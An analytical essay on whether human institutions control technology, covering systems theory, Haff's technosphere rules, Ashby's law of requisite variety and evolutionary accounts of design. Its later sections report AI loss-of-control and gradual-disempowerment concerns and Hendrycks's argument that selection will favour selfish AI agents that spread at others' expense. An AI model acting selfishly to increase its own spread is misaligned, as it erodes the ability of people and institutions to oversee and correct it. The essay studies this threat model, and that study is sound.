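# Do human institutions control technology, or does technology control itself?

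## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Technology and human institutions shape each other. An institution here is any organised body or system of rules through which people act together, such as a state, a regulator, a company, a court or a treaty. Writers in systems theory, Earth science and AI governance disagree about how much institutions control the direction of technology. Some think institutions still set that direction, though slowly and with many mistakes. Others think human control over it is marginal, and a few even think large technological systems have purposes of their own.

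Many people shape social media, but nobody planned the whole. Engineers write the software using programming languages, libraries and networks that other people made earlier, users decide which features catch on, and legislatures pass privacy laws. Edward Lee, an engineer for some 40 years, argues in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that nobody controls the technology. He suggests that Facebook may owe more to teenagers than to its software engineers, and that privacy laws have mostly produced small print and annoying pop-ups. "We never had control," he writes, "and we can't lose what we don't have." Yet he adds that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that we have no control, and much of the dispute depends on whether such nudging counts as control.

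Three terms from systems theory recur throughout the debate. A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that adjust to one another, so that the whole behaves in ways no part planned. *A World of Views* (2014) applies the idea to society together with its machines, which it describes as a densely connected network of agents, most of them still people with a little technological help, that organises itself, regulates itself and adapts. Emergence is the appearance in the whole of a pattern that none of the parts has or intends, such as a traffic jam on a road where every driver wants to keep moving. Co-evolution means that technology and society each alter the conditions under which the other develops. In Edward Lee's example, Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook. There is some experimental evidence that a platform can change its users, though it comes from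 X rather than Facebook. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 field experiment on roughly 5,000 X users, in which switching on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes. The shift persisted after they went back to the chronological feed.

None of this vocabulary settles who is in control. A city is a complex adaptive system, and its council can still close a street.

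### Three claims in one

The sceptical position bundles together three claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that technology learns from its environment better than living things do (the learning claim). *Living in Living Cities* (2011) distinguishes learning, which is adaptation within a lifetime, from evolution, which is adaptation across generations. Both change how a system responds to similar circumstances, so "learning" might cover either. A fair comparison has to use the same sense for both sides, comparing a program that adjusts its rules during an afternoon with an animal that learns, or successive versions of a design with successive generations of a species. Even then, it is unclear whether the technology or its engineers did the learning, since engineers do much of the redesigning between versions. Technology that learns fast can still be under human control. For example,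 a spam filter may learn all day while the person who runs the mail server remains free to switch it off.

The no-controller claim is that no human institution controls technology's overall course. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) contains a mild version: emerging technologies compete and improve, and no one centrally plans the result at a planetary level. This is hard to dispute, but it does not rule out human control, which does not require a central planner. Kevin Kelly goes further in *The Technium*, writing that the technium, his word for technology as a whole, "moves relentlessly forward" and that societies generally do not abandon a new technology for an earlier one. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes a more technical argument that designers can control individual artefacts, but that at large scale the interactions among artefacts produce nonlinear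 effects, the link between cause and effect breaks down, and control becomes infeasible.

The self-direction claim is that something in the technology itself sets the course. Demetis and Allen Lee (2018), in *When Humans Using the IT Artifact Becomes IT Using the Human Artifact*, argue that the system of technology now shapes and uses human beings, whereas it used to be the other way round. *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017) reports a similar view from Peter Haff, for whom the technosphere, the worldwide network of artefacts, infrastructure, organisations and the people in them, has purposes of its own. The same paper notes that if people could not influence technology at a large scale, efforts such as the UN's sustainable development goals would be futile. But that consequence follows from the no-controller claim alone, because human goals would be just as futile if nothing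 were in charge.

Sceptics most easily go wrong when they infer "it controls itself" from "nobody controls it". Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon who each used an automatic system to reprice their stock. The two systems interacted and drove the price of one book past $23 million, which made a sale impossible. Nothing was in control of the price. Neither the sellers nor Amazon wanted this outcome, and it would be strange to say that the programs did.

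The self-direction claim is true only if the system contains a centre of control, meaning a part or pattern that senses the system's state, holds it to some target and acts to restore it after a disturbance. The repricing programs each did some sensing and acting, but together they did not hold the price to any target.

### What it takes to be in control

People who warn about losing control of AI seldom define control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where success is not a foregone conclusion. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of states any of which would do. This definition excludes making the sun rise, which would happen anyway, winning a lottery without cheating, which depends on luck, and travelling at twice the speed of light, which physics forbids.

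They leave open who or what can hold control. It may be a person, a company, a loose research community or, if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, an AI system. The goals don't have to be written down. On their account, mathematics as a field has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although no one set that goal and observers infer it from what mathematicians do. Systems can also form without a designer and still pursue something. This broad view of control is fair to the claim that technology directs itself, since it does not rule the claim out by definition. It also makes it rather easy to see goals everywhere, and they concede that attributing goals may be subjective.

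Being in control then has four requirements, which are easiest to see in their example of a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time at a reasonable cost.

The company has to be able to set goals and change them. When bad weather closes a road, it must choose another means of transport or a later date, and sometimes cancel if the alternatives cost more than the job earns. It also needs a working feedback loop, in which somebody finds out where the parcels are, somebody decides what to do, drivers do it, and the next round of information shows what difference it made. The company often acts indirectly, by setting constraints and bonuses so that the drivers' own choices tend to serve its goals.

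It also needs requisite variety, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for having enough different responses to match the disturbances one faces. A spare truck is enough for a breakdown, but not for an earthquake that stops most of the fleet. A response counts only if it comes in time and the company is willing to use it, so capacity that the company's own rules keep idle doesn't help. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole where they meet. A driver's goal of learning guitar doesn't affect the company. But suppose the company pays a bonus for delivering every parcel, and counts a parcel as delivered when a driver scans a barcode at the right address. A driver could scan the barcode and keep the parcel, and the company's records would still show it as delivered.

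Variety and alignment often conflict. A driver with wide discretion can get around more obstacles but can also stray further from what the company wants.

### Whose control, and of what

"Are humans in control?" has no answer until someone specifies which humans and which goal. Chin and colleagues define a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system for reaching it. Its value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system would reach it reliably, and "no" otherwise. Someone is in control of g if they have available at least one s for which f(g, s) = yes. Being in control of g does not guarantee being in control of a different goal h, even when h is a sub-goal of g. Control is also a matter of degree, because no system copes with every possible disturbance.

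If a truck skids into a ditch, the driver has lost control, but the company can send a replacement and still deliver. If the driver steals the load, the driver is in control and the company is not. Control also differs between citizens and states. A single user who dislikes what a platform does with personal data can do little except leave, while a state can penalise the platform or change the law it operates under.

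Edward Lee finds it patently absurd to suppose that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything. Chin and colleagues partly agree, since humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. They do count the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, as a case in which humanity sensed a problem, decided and acted. But one would expect control to be weakest at the level of all humanity. States, companies and regulators are better placed, and Lee allows that they can nudge with incentives and penalties, which is exactly how the delivery company manages its drivers. If a nudge reliably moves the outcome, it is control by the definition above. To that extent the disagreement is about the word "control". The remaining question is factual, namely whether the nudges work, and work soon enough to matter.

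People can lose control without any machine gaining it, a point Chin and colleagues emphasise. AI-generated evidence is easy to produce and hard to check, so enough of it could overwhelm a court that can handle an occasional forgery, even though no AI system has any stake in the verdict. Many organisations can also lose control together. According to a figure they cite, three companies accounted for 88% of business use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a fault at one supplier could disable many of its customers at once. Gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in many small steps and humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, would not need a machine in charge either.

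### Three tests

Because a definition does not specify what to look for, three tests follow. None of these authors proposed them, but they draw on Chin and colleagues' account of control.

The intervention test is whether an institution's action changes the outcome as intended, and in time. The no-controller claim gains support if serious attempts by several kinds of institution leave the outcome where it would have been anyway, or take effect only after the damage is done. It loses support if an attempt shifts the outcome in the intended direction while that still matters. The test has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the action, because a ban on a product that buyers were already giving up is very weak evidence of control.

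Privacy law shows how hard the test can be to apply. Edward Lee treats it as a failure, and he may well be right about privacy, though he offers no measurements. But the pop-ups are a sign that the laws changed what companies do, even though they didn't achieve their goal. That looks more like the barcode bonus than like a technology no one can control. A failed law also shows only that a particular legislature lacked control over a particular goal.

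The resistance test is whether the system returns to its old course after an intervention, and whether people or machine processes bring it back. A return caused by machine processes, with no person or firm pushing for it, would support the self-direction claim. It would count against the claim if the system stayed on its new course, or if identifiable people put it back, such as a company that lobbied for repeal or users who preferred the old version. In that last case, the regulator would have lost control to other people. Kelly's observation in *The Technium* that societies seldom go back to an earlier technology is consistent with either human control or self-direction, because it doesn't identify who or what keeps them from going back.

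The hard case, which Demetis and Lee have in mind, is when people push for a technology but the technology around them has shaped what they want. A useful test is to change their incentives and see whether the return stops. If it does, it depended on human choices that an institution can influence.

The target test is whether the system holds steady some quantity that no human group chose. It is the most demanding of the three tests, and the self-direction claim depends on it. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps an office within two degrees of that temperature. If someone opens a window on a cold day, the heating brings the temperature back without anyone's help, so the thermostat passes the resistance test. But it fails the target test because a person chose the 20°C, and that person has control. The booksellers' programs fail the target test for a different reason. If someone had reset the price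 by hand, the programs would presumably have driven it up again, but there is no sign that they were holding it at any particular level.

Technology would appear to control itself if some quantity stayed within a range that no firm, state or body of users wanted, because something in the system counteracted disturbances. Drift or runaway growth would count against this, as would finding that somebody chose the level. Steadiness that takes no action to maintain would also count against it, since a boulder at the bottom of a valley stays put without controlling anything. Human goals have to count as human even when they are unwritten. Otherwise, mathematicians' habit of looking for theorems would be mistaken for a machine's purpose.

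By these tests, an unintended outcome is weak evidence. Some loss of control is ordinary: people miss trains and governments lose elections, as Chin and colleagues point out. An outcome that one party did not intend may be what another wanted, as with the stolen load. It may also be outside anyone's goals without interfering with them, as when delivery vans clog a street but the parcels still arrive. Demetis and Lee illustrate their argument with the Flash Crash, the sudden collapse of the Dow Jones share index in 2010. An unplanned collapse like this could happen in a market that runs itself, in a market that nothing runs, or in a market that fails briefly and whose regulators then change the rules. Since control includes the ability to reset goals and try again, an unintended outcome becomes stronger evidence only after people have noticed it, seriously tried to change it, and got the same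 outcome again.

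## The theory that large-scale technology governs its human parts

Peter Haff, a physicist by training who taught geology and engineering at Duke University, has given the fullest argument that technology runs itself and that people are among its parts. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had already argued in a 1954 book, translated as *The Technological Society*, that "technique" had become autonomous. By technique he meant every method people adopt for the sake of efficiency, including office procedures and propaganda as well as machines. He considered it autonomous because people tended to adopt the more efficient method regardless of their morals or politics. Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, quotes Ellul's phrase for the result: "the new and specific milieu in which man is required to exist".

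*Autonomous Technology: Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought* (1977), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, is largely a study of other people's fears, though writers often cite Winner alongside Ellul. He traces these fears from *Frankenstein* to Ellul without concluding that machines have a will. He thought that people tend to adjust their goals to suit the means they already have, which he called reverse adaptation, and that technologies regulate how people live much as laws do. Since people can amend laws, he wanted those who would have to live with a technology to help plan it. His work therefore supports the idea of lock-in, in which past investment and dependence make a technology hard to abandon, but gives little support to the idea that technology directs itself.

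Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, credits both men with undermining the idea that people act as independent agents in the modern technological world. He aims to put their claim on a more physical basis, using principles that should hold for any large system, whatever it is made of.

### People as parts

Geologists divide the outer Earth into spheres of air, water, rock and living matter. Haff adds the technosphere, a word that the Canadian engineer John Milsum had already used in 1968. It includes power stations, farms, cities and computers, as well as governments, religious institutions, office memos and people. In Mendes's reconstruction, a sphere spans the globe, takes resources from older spheres while leaving them in working order, recycles its materials and runs autonomously. The technosphere has each of these properties to some degree, though it recycles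 badly.

Haff calls a system organised if a short description captures what its many parts do together. A car's parts, for example, together move people and goods quickly and safely along roads. He describes the technosphere as a system that finds and extracts energy, mostly from fossil fuels, and uses it to support itself and its essential parts, including people. The world had perhaps 10 million people before technology and 7.2 billion in 2014, so by his estimate about 999 in every 1,000 people owe their existence to technology.

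He also calls the technosphere autonomous, but in a weaker sense than usual. People can influence it, but he claims it "will tend to resist attempts to compromise its function".

Six rules support this claim, and most of them depend on size. Haff sorts the things around any system by whether they are much smaller than the system, about the same size, or much larger. For a person, a transistor is much smaller, another person or a car is about the same size, and a city is much larger.

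Under the rule of inaccessibility, a large system cannot act directly on one of its small parts. A person who tries to pick up a single cell of a leaf picks up the whole leaf. To reach one transistor, a person needs a microscope with a manipulator arm, which passes the movement down from one scale to the next. Similarly, the technosphere acts on people through phones, salesmen, police officers and utility bills. Haff thinks these intermediaries mislead us, because we notice the bill and overlook the system behind it.

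The rule of impotence is that most people cannot significantly change a large technological system, just as one person's complaint seldom changes a bureaucracy's policy. Haff reasons that a system that responded to each of its small parts would be constantly pushed around more or less at random and could not do its job. There are exceptions. In 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree and set off a blackout that affected 50 million people. He argues that such cascades have to be rare, or the system would not last.

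Together these two rules imply the rule of reciprocity, that a person can interact directly only with systems of about his or her own size. A driver can steer a car but cannot directly control the transport network. People are therefore surrounded by objects they designed and can handle, and Haff believes this encourages them to think they created and control the whole technological system.

Under the rule of control, a person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than he or she has. Haff's example is a navy ship. Its designers suppress as many unwanted movements and failures as they can think of and give the captain a simple chain of command, so that the ship the captain deals with is no more complex than the captain. Nobody designed the technosphere this way, and no world leader has a position from which to steer it.

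The last two rules describe an exchange between the system and its parts. Most people must do something that keeps the technosphere going, such as holding a job or paying taxes (the rule of performance). In return, the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and work (the rule of provision), as a railway must keep its tracks smooth for its carriages to run. People sometimes keep working because they would otherwise lose their wage or food supply, and sometimes because they enjoy the work. The exchange can also drive its own growth. Smartphones gave people something they wanted, and the market in apps that grew up around them gave people more reasons to own one.

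Haff admits that the six rules reduce logically to four, since reciprocity contains inaccessibility and impotence. He also says they are less crisp than the laws of physics and are based more on qualitative observation than on precise experiment. This is a considerable concession, because he calls the resulting state of human affairs a physical necessity.

Haff later added a rule of agency, which he states in *Technosphere* (2023). Under this rule, every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival, even without consciousness or intention. He also restated the older rules to fit. In 2014, the rule of provision required a system to supply a tolerable environment for its parts. In the 2023 version, the system acts to make sure its parts do their work, by enabling, compelling, constraining or rewarding them. The later wording implies that something monitors the parts and responds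 to them, which the earlier wording did not.

### The refrigerator and the grid

A householder can unplug a refrigerator at any time, but Haff holds that people cannot shut down the power grid that feeds it, except briefly. He says in an interview with the media philosopher Erich Hörl (Hörl and Haff) that people may have authority locally, but "at the large scale the system runs itself".

By his rules, a householder can act directly on a refrigerator because the two are similar in size. The grid is so much larger that one customer who stops using power leaves it unchanged. Millions of people depend on the grid for food storage, pumped water and hospital equipment. When part of it fails, many of them work to restore it, helped by a good deal of automatic equipment. A speaker in Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* describes this as the grid defending and repairing itself "as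 if it were autonomous".

The "as if" matters because the argument shows only that a grid would probably come back after a shutdown, and the resistance test also depends on who brings it back. Repair crews work for wages, the company wants to sell electricity, and customers want their food to stay cold. The automatic equipment helps, using settings that engineers chose. All these goals belong to people, even if none of them thinks about the grid as a whole. A hospital would be just as hard to close for good, since patients and staff would object and the town would soon want another, but nobody concludes that the hospital runs itself.

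"Cannot" may also mean two different things. The phrase "except briefly" implies that people can turn the power off. They supposedly cannot leave it off, but that depends on how much they want the electricity. To test whether the grid would persist regardless of its users' wishes, one could give all of them another supply, such as solar panels and batteries, and then disconnect the old lines. If machinery re-energised the lines although no customer wanted the power and no firm hoped to sell it, Haff would be right in the strong sense. If the lines stayed dead, the grid had been hard to shut off because people needed electricity.

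Still, Haff is right that the dependence is real. A government has little option to end the electricity supply if doing so would ruin its own population. But hardly anyone wants to end it. Institutions want to change what fuel a grid burns, how much its electricity costs, or how often it fails, and they can try to do this while the power stays on. The refrigerator argument gives no reason to think these attempts must fail.

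### Ashby's law

Haff's rule of control relies on the law of requisite variety, which Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Unlike the other rules, this one has a proof, and a small example can show how it works.

A dial has one pointer and the twelve hours marked around it. A disturbance can leave the pointer at any hour. A controller sees where it is and can leave it alone, push it forward one hour, or push it forward two. The same response to two different starting hours always leaves the pointer at two different hours. How small a set of final positions can the controller guarantee?

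The pointer can end at a given position, say 3 o'clock, in only three ways. It starts at 3 and the controller leaves it alone, it starts at 2 and the controller pushes it one hour, or it starts at 1 and the controller pushes it two hours. Each final position can therefore result from at most three of the twelve disturbances, one for each response. However skilled the controller is, the twelve disturbances must lead to at least 12/3 = 4 final positions. The controller can achieve this minimum by always moving the pointer forward to the next of 3, 6, 9 and 12, or leaving it alone if it is already at one of them.

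With r disturbances and c responses, under the same condition, at least r/c outcomes remain, as the online notes *Ashby Ch 11* put it. Measuring variety by logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, twelve disturbances have a variety of about 3.58 bits and three responses about 1.58 bits. That leaves 2 bits of uncontrolled variety, which is the information needed to specify which of the four positions the pointer will end up in.

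Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, K, for buffering. Buffering is anything that weakens disturbances before the controller has to act, as the walls of a house do for its heating system. In the example, one bit of buffering would lower the bound from four outcomes to two. Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) relates the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

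A large system can still be controllable, because an institution can change the numbers on either side. One way is to add responses. Suppose a second person joins the controller and can push the pointer by zero, three, six or nine hours. Alone, this newcomer could at best limit the pointer to three final positions. But the controller's three possible pushes combine with the newcomer's four to make twelve, from zero to eleven hours, which is enough variety to bring the pointer to 12 from anywhere on the dial. Institutions also add responses when they divide work among departments, hire specialists or let inspectors choose among several penalties.

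The institution can also restrict what the system does. If someone fits pegs to the dial so that a disturbance can leave the pointer only at 1, 2 or 3, the original three responses can bring it to 3 every time. The designers of Haff's navy ship restrict the ship in this way for the captain, and product standards, speed limits and licences do the same for regulators. An institution may also need less precision than it seems. If it only needs the pointer to rest at 3, 6, 9 or 12, the two uncontrolled bits do no harm. Chin and colleagues' definition of control allows such goals.

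The body of Haff's 2014 paper correctly states Ashby's law, which says that a controller needs at least as many effective responses (M) as there are disturbances (N). But his one-line version compares the number of behaviours the system has with the number the person has. A car can behave in countless ways that don't affect whether it stays in its lane, and the driver doesn't need a response to each. Berrisford (2019) remarks in *Ashby's law of requisite variety* that applying the law to human institutions is arguably more art than science. M and N have no values until someone specifies which quantities must stay within which limits.

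Haff does not count either of them for the technosphere. Instead, he argued in 2023 that the technosphere has kept going for years at global scale although people do not understand its dynamics, which suggests that it has more modes of behaviour than any human controller knows of or could regulate. That may be true, but a forest also keeps going without anyone fully understanding it, and foresters can still decide how much timber to cut.

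His better point is that a shipyard fits a ship's controls before it sails, whereas the technosphere grew piecemeal and acquired no overall steering. Institutions that want to restrict it now have to do so while everyone depends on it. Adding staff and giving them more discretion also means more people whose goals may diverge from the institution's own. These are good reasons to expect control to be difficult and incomplete, but even combined with Ashby's law, they do not prove that it is impossible.

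### From one person to an institution

The example of the second controller at the dial shows a wider gap in the theory. Haff's rules of impotence, control and reciprocity are about "most humans" or "a human", but he then concludes that the technosphere is beyond human control. This would follow if institutions were no more capable than their individual members.

Haff's own scheme suggests otherwise, because it sorts things by relative size. A power grid is much larger than a person but about the same size as a national government, so under the rule of reciprocity the government and the grid can act on each other directly. The theory therefore gives no reason why an energy ministry should be as powerless over the grid as an individual customer is, though it does suggest that the customer will have trouble influencing the ministry.

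In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, Jonathan Donges and three colleagues make a similar distinction in their alternative to Haff's theory. They separate individuals' influence over states, companies and other social bodies from those bodies' influence over technology, which they call macro-agency. Macro-agency comes from the agency of individuals, not a separate will, but it works differently because past decisions and self-imposed rules constrain an institution more than they constrain a person. Haff concentrates on individuals' direct influence over large technical systems, which is the route least likely to work. For example, someone with no direct influence over the electricity network may still help elect a government that can change it.

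Haff would presumably reply that governments are parts of the technosphere too, since his definition includes them. That definition makes the theory harder to test than it looks. If a state closes a power station, the event can be described as an institution controlling technology or as one part of the technosphere rearranging another. The claim that the technosphere governs people also includes the familiar fact that tax offices and employers govern people, so it is little help in deciding whether machines govern tax offices. For this reason Donges and colleagues try to separate social structures from technical ones such as the internet, though they admit that the line is not always clear.

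Haff's treatment of leaders raises the same problem. He accepts that a few people move large systems. Cooperative leaders, such as Steve Jobs, help a system do what it needs to survive. Adversarial leaders, such as Gandhi and Mandela, oppose a key part of how it functions. Haff attributes their success to a tight coupling among people that emerges under system-wide stress, such as political repression, and which he says leaders cannot create on demand. This may be historically accurate, but if Haff credits the system both when leaders serve it and when they defeat it, very little could count as evidence of human control.

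His case is stronger at the scale of the whole planet. No institution is as large as the technosphere, so even a big state might be too small to move it alone, and there is no world leader to do so. But states can combine, and only the historical record, not a rule about size, can show whether they have done so effectively.

Donges and colleagues think the record counts against Haff. They see "at best mixed evidence" that technology follows dynamics totally independent of human intentions, and they cite the ban on CFCs and Germany's exit from nuclear power as policies that abandoned a large-scale technology. Part of this objection doesn't apply to Haff, because he allows people some influence. Donges and colleagues agree with him that large-scale technology has inertia. The owners of fossil-fuel plants want to recover what they spent, and much of society wants to keep using the energy, so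 a rapid switch to renewables meets resistance. But in their account, the resistance comes from owners and users with recognisable interests, whom an institution could buy out, tax or outvote.

One piece of evidence in the same paper favours Haff's view. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, simulates population, capital, farming, resources and pollution as a deterministic system, without any planner who steers towards a goal. It has reproduced the world's resource use and pollution since the early 1970s remarkably well, as one would expect if nobody was steering. But a model that fits a period in which people did not seriously try to change course may still be a poor guide to what would happen if they did.

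Their most interesting objection is that people form theories about their situation and act on them, and Haff's rules contain no term for this. Believing a theory about society can even make it true or false, as the history of economic institutions shows. For example, if a legislature accepted Haff's theory that nobody can redirect technology, it would stop trying, and technology would then go its own way, as predicted. A legislature alarmed by that prospect might instead pass a law. In the interview, Haff compares people to molecules in a wave, but molecules can't learn about waves and act differently as a result. Mendes accepts much of Haff's picture, including the technosphere's growing autonomy, but still concludes that only people can reduce its waste, because through them it can become aware of how it works and change course.

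Haff answered the paper in 2023. He takes its objection to be that a physical view of the technosphere doesn't fit with sustainable development founded on humanitarian principles. He replies that a detached view, which attends to physical necessity, defines how far such principles can reach and which goals people can achieve. The general point is right, because a policy that ignored the second law of thermodynamics would fail however humane it was.

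But the reply addresses only one of the objections. It does not address collective agency or reflection, and it does not show that any particular goal lies beyond the physical limit. Haff's framework may not be able to show this. *3.2 Technosphere Now* says that the technosphere has no equation of motion, because nobody can list in advance the states it might occupy, and that its behaviour is unpredictable even statistically except over short periods. Such a theory can still rule things out, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion without predicting the weather. But it needs grounds for doing so, and rules drawn from qualitative observation are a weak basis for telling a government that its plan is physically impossible.

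His own advice in the same chapter also assumes more human influence than the theory seems to permit. He thinks human well-being requires growing energy use, which cannot continue indefinitely, and he proposes a short-term compromise. People would support more energy consumption, and the technosphere would acquiesce to directing it to sectors such as medicine or capturing carbon from the air. It is unclear who could agree to this on the technosphere's behalf. In practice, governments and companies would have to direct the energy, and if they could do so reliably, they would control technology in that respect.

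### Purpose and persistence

The claim that the technosphere directs itself requires a centre of control that holds the system to a target, so it matters whether the technosphere has a purpose. Haff often implies that it does. He tells Hörl that "it's trying to survive" and that "it's doing whatever is in its own best interests." The rule of agency is more cautious, since it disclaims consciousness and intention. Dropping consciousness is reasonable enough, because a thermostat can hold a room at a temperature without it.

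However, Haff (2018) attributes the purpose of surviving to everything he calls a system. In *3.3 Regulative and constitutive rules*, he applies his general rules to all systems, from mobile phones to governments and military alliances. A phone lasts for several years because its owner charges it and keeps it dry. If that is enough for the phone to have the purpose of surviving, then saying that the technosphere has this purpose means only that it has lasted.

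Haff's physical argument leads to the same conclusion. He reasons that any system that lasts much longer than its parts must be arranged so that it reliably finds energy, because otherwise it would have run down. This is true, but it only describes which systems are left to observe. Every restaurant that has been open for fifty years has somehow covered its costs, including those whose owners never thought about survival and happened to be on a busy street. A system's long life is evidence that the conditions for it were met, but it doesn't show whether anything in the system worked to meet them.

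If purpose means more than persistence, a system with a purpose must respond to threats to its survival and try something else if the first response fails. Haff's driverless car is a good example of such behavior, since it brakes or swerves as the situation requires. An observer can identify its sensors, its program and the passenger who chose the destination, and can block the road and watch the car take another route. Haff identifies no sensor in the technosphere and nothing that compares its state with a target. He describes feedback loops between people and the systems around them, but such loops can drive growth without regulating anything, as in the spread of apps and smartphones.

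The obvious quantity to examine for the target test is energy use, but Haff expects energy use to accelerate. He reasons that when energy is plentiful, a system has more ways to increase its consumption than to keep it fixed. He could answer that the target is survival, and that energy use is free to vary. He would then need to show that the technosphere corrects threats to its survival in ways that no firm, state or body of users was already pursuing for its own reasons. In 2014 he wrote only that stresses such as climate change might produce a first step towards "thermostatic" behaviour in the technosphere. He suggested that this step would come about through the same coupling among people that made Gandhi and Mandela effective, which is also how one would expect people to begin taking control.

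## The theory that selection and competition steer technology

Selection can give technology a direction that nobody chose, even if nothing in the technology has a purpose, so the theory doesn't depend on Haff's claim that large systems act to survive. The theory requires three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for living things: members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some variants must spread faster than others (selection).

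Designs can meet all three conditions for natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of web browsers. Browsers differed in speed, security and features such as tabs and pop-up blockers. Each new version kept much of the previous one, and companies also copied their rivals, so successful features passed from product to product. Users downloaded some browsers far more than others. Microsoft tried to protect Internet Explorer by stopping users from removing it, but people left as more websites failed to work in it. Microsoft ended support for it in 2022 in favour of Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome.

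### Engineers as agents of mutation

Edward Lee uses the term "digital creationism" for the belief that someone deliberately decided every aspect of a technology. In *Are We Losing Control?* he admits that he believed this about his own software for most of his career. He now compares it to a shopper taking credit for a bag of groceries as if he had also developed the car and the farms. In his account, engineers are agents of mutation. They produce variants, but their tools influence those variants more than their decisions do. Users, rivals, laws and prices form the selection environment, which determines which variants spread.

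He borrows an illustration from the French philosopher Émile-Auguste Chartier, who wrote as Alain. Boatbuilders in Brittany built each fishing boat by copying another. A very badly made boat sank after a voyage or two, so nobody copied it. Alain concluded that the sea itself fashioned the boats.

If Lee is right, users share the responsibility for what they get. He suggests that if Facebook's users had been happy to pay for social networking, its engineers might have built something entirely different. He also thinks it is naive to expect bad outcomes to disappear if all technologists behaved ethically. Suppose a hundred honest developers each release a news app, and a few of the apps happen to show slightly more alarming headlines. People open those apps more often. Some of the other developers go out of business and the rest imitate what seems to work, so after a few years most of the surviving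 apps are alarming, even though no developer set out to frighten anyone.

The comparison with mutation has limits. Genetic mutations occur regardless of whether they will help, but a naval architect can calculate that a hull will capsize and discard the drawing before the boat is built. The more designs engineers reject in advance for their own reasons, the less the outside environment affects which designs survive.

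A bigger difference between the sea and a market is that people can change a market. Dog breeders cannot write genes, but they have produced greyhounds and dachshunds by choosing which dogs breed. Lee's nudges would work similarly. He wants laws that act on users as well as producers, for example by teaching the public that businesses pay the maker of the game Pokémon GO to place Pokémon near them to attract customers. He says outlawing particular technologies won't be effective, and he worries that breaking up monopolies could speed up mutation. These are predictions, not findings, and they don't follow from the evolutionary theory alone.

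### Who sets the selection environment

A market is an institution that can change which design dominates without designing anything itself. For example, suppose design A starts with annual sales of 10 units and grows 10% a year, while design B starts with 90 units and grows 5% a year. After 50 years, A sells about 1,174 units a year and B about 1,032, so A's market share has risen from 10% to 53% without any buyer or seller choosing that figure.

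Now suppose a government puts a levy on A at the start, which cuts its growth to 3% a year. After 50 years A sells about 44 units, four times as many as at first, but holds only 4% of the market. The government has banned nothing, but by setting the selection environment it has decided which design dominates. Anyone who can do this reliably has control in the sense defined earlier.

Timing matters a great deal here. The ratio of A's sales to B's changes each year by the same factor, so its value after t years is

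A/B = (10/90) × (1.10/1.05)^t

The levy lowers A's annual growth factor from 1.10 to 1.03. If the government waits 50 years before imposing it, A's share falls from 53% to about 30% in the next 50 years and returns to 10% about 121 years after the levy begins. The government still has some control over A's growth, but probably not over any outcome that its present citizens will live to see.

The growth rates in the example are fixed, and no unit of A ever turns into a unit of B. Real engineers also change designs between versions. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because it doesn't depend on genes or biology, separates the two effects:

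change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × d)/W

Here z is the value of some trait in each variant, w is the factor by which that variant grows, W is the average growth factor, and d is the change in the trait from one version to the next. The first term, a covariance, measures selection, and the second, an average, measures redesign.

Let z be 1 for design A and 0 for design B, so that the average of z is A's market share. In the first year the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045 and W is 1.055, so selection raises A's share by 0.0043, from 10% to 10.43%. But if engineers converted about 4.1% of A's units to design B every year, the redesign term would be −0.0043 and A would stay at 10% indefinitely. The equation leaves open whether selection outweighs deliberate redesign, which depends on the technology and on whether engineers redesign for their own reasons or copy whatever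 is selling.

### When rivals cannot set it together

One government alone may not be able to set the environment. Suppose two states of equal size each begin with the market described above and don't trade with each other, and only one imposes the levy. After 50 years A holds 4% of the market in the state with the levy, 53% in the other, and 37% across both. The state with the levy controls its own market but not A's share of the world market.

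The market without the levy is also about twice as large by then. If sales bring wealth, and wealth brings military power, the first state will come under pressure to repeal its levy. It may do so even if both governments would have preferred A to stay at 4%. Each can reason that its own levy costs it a lot but only partly changes the world outcome.

This loss of control is real, but it comes from the relations between states rather than from design A. An enforceable agreement would restore the control that neither state has alone. A state with a large enough market might also regain control without an agreement, by refusing imports made with A until foreign producers change their methods. The no-controller claim therefore needs evidence that rivals cannot reach such agreements in time, not just that they compete.

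### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applies the theory to AI. He argues that Lewontin's conditions will hold because companies and armies will want AI agents with different goals and constraints, new agents will reuse code, data or training methods from old ones, and some agents will spread more than others. He adds the premise that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

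He calls a system "selfish" if its behaviour tends to increase its own spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males. This lets them mate sooner and leave more offspring, though they have no idea of fitness.

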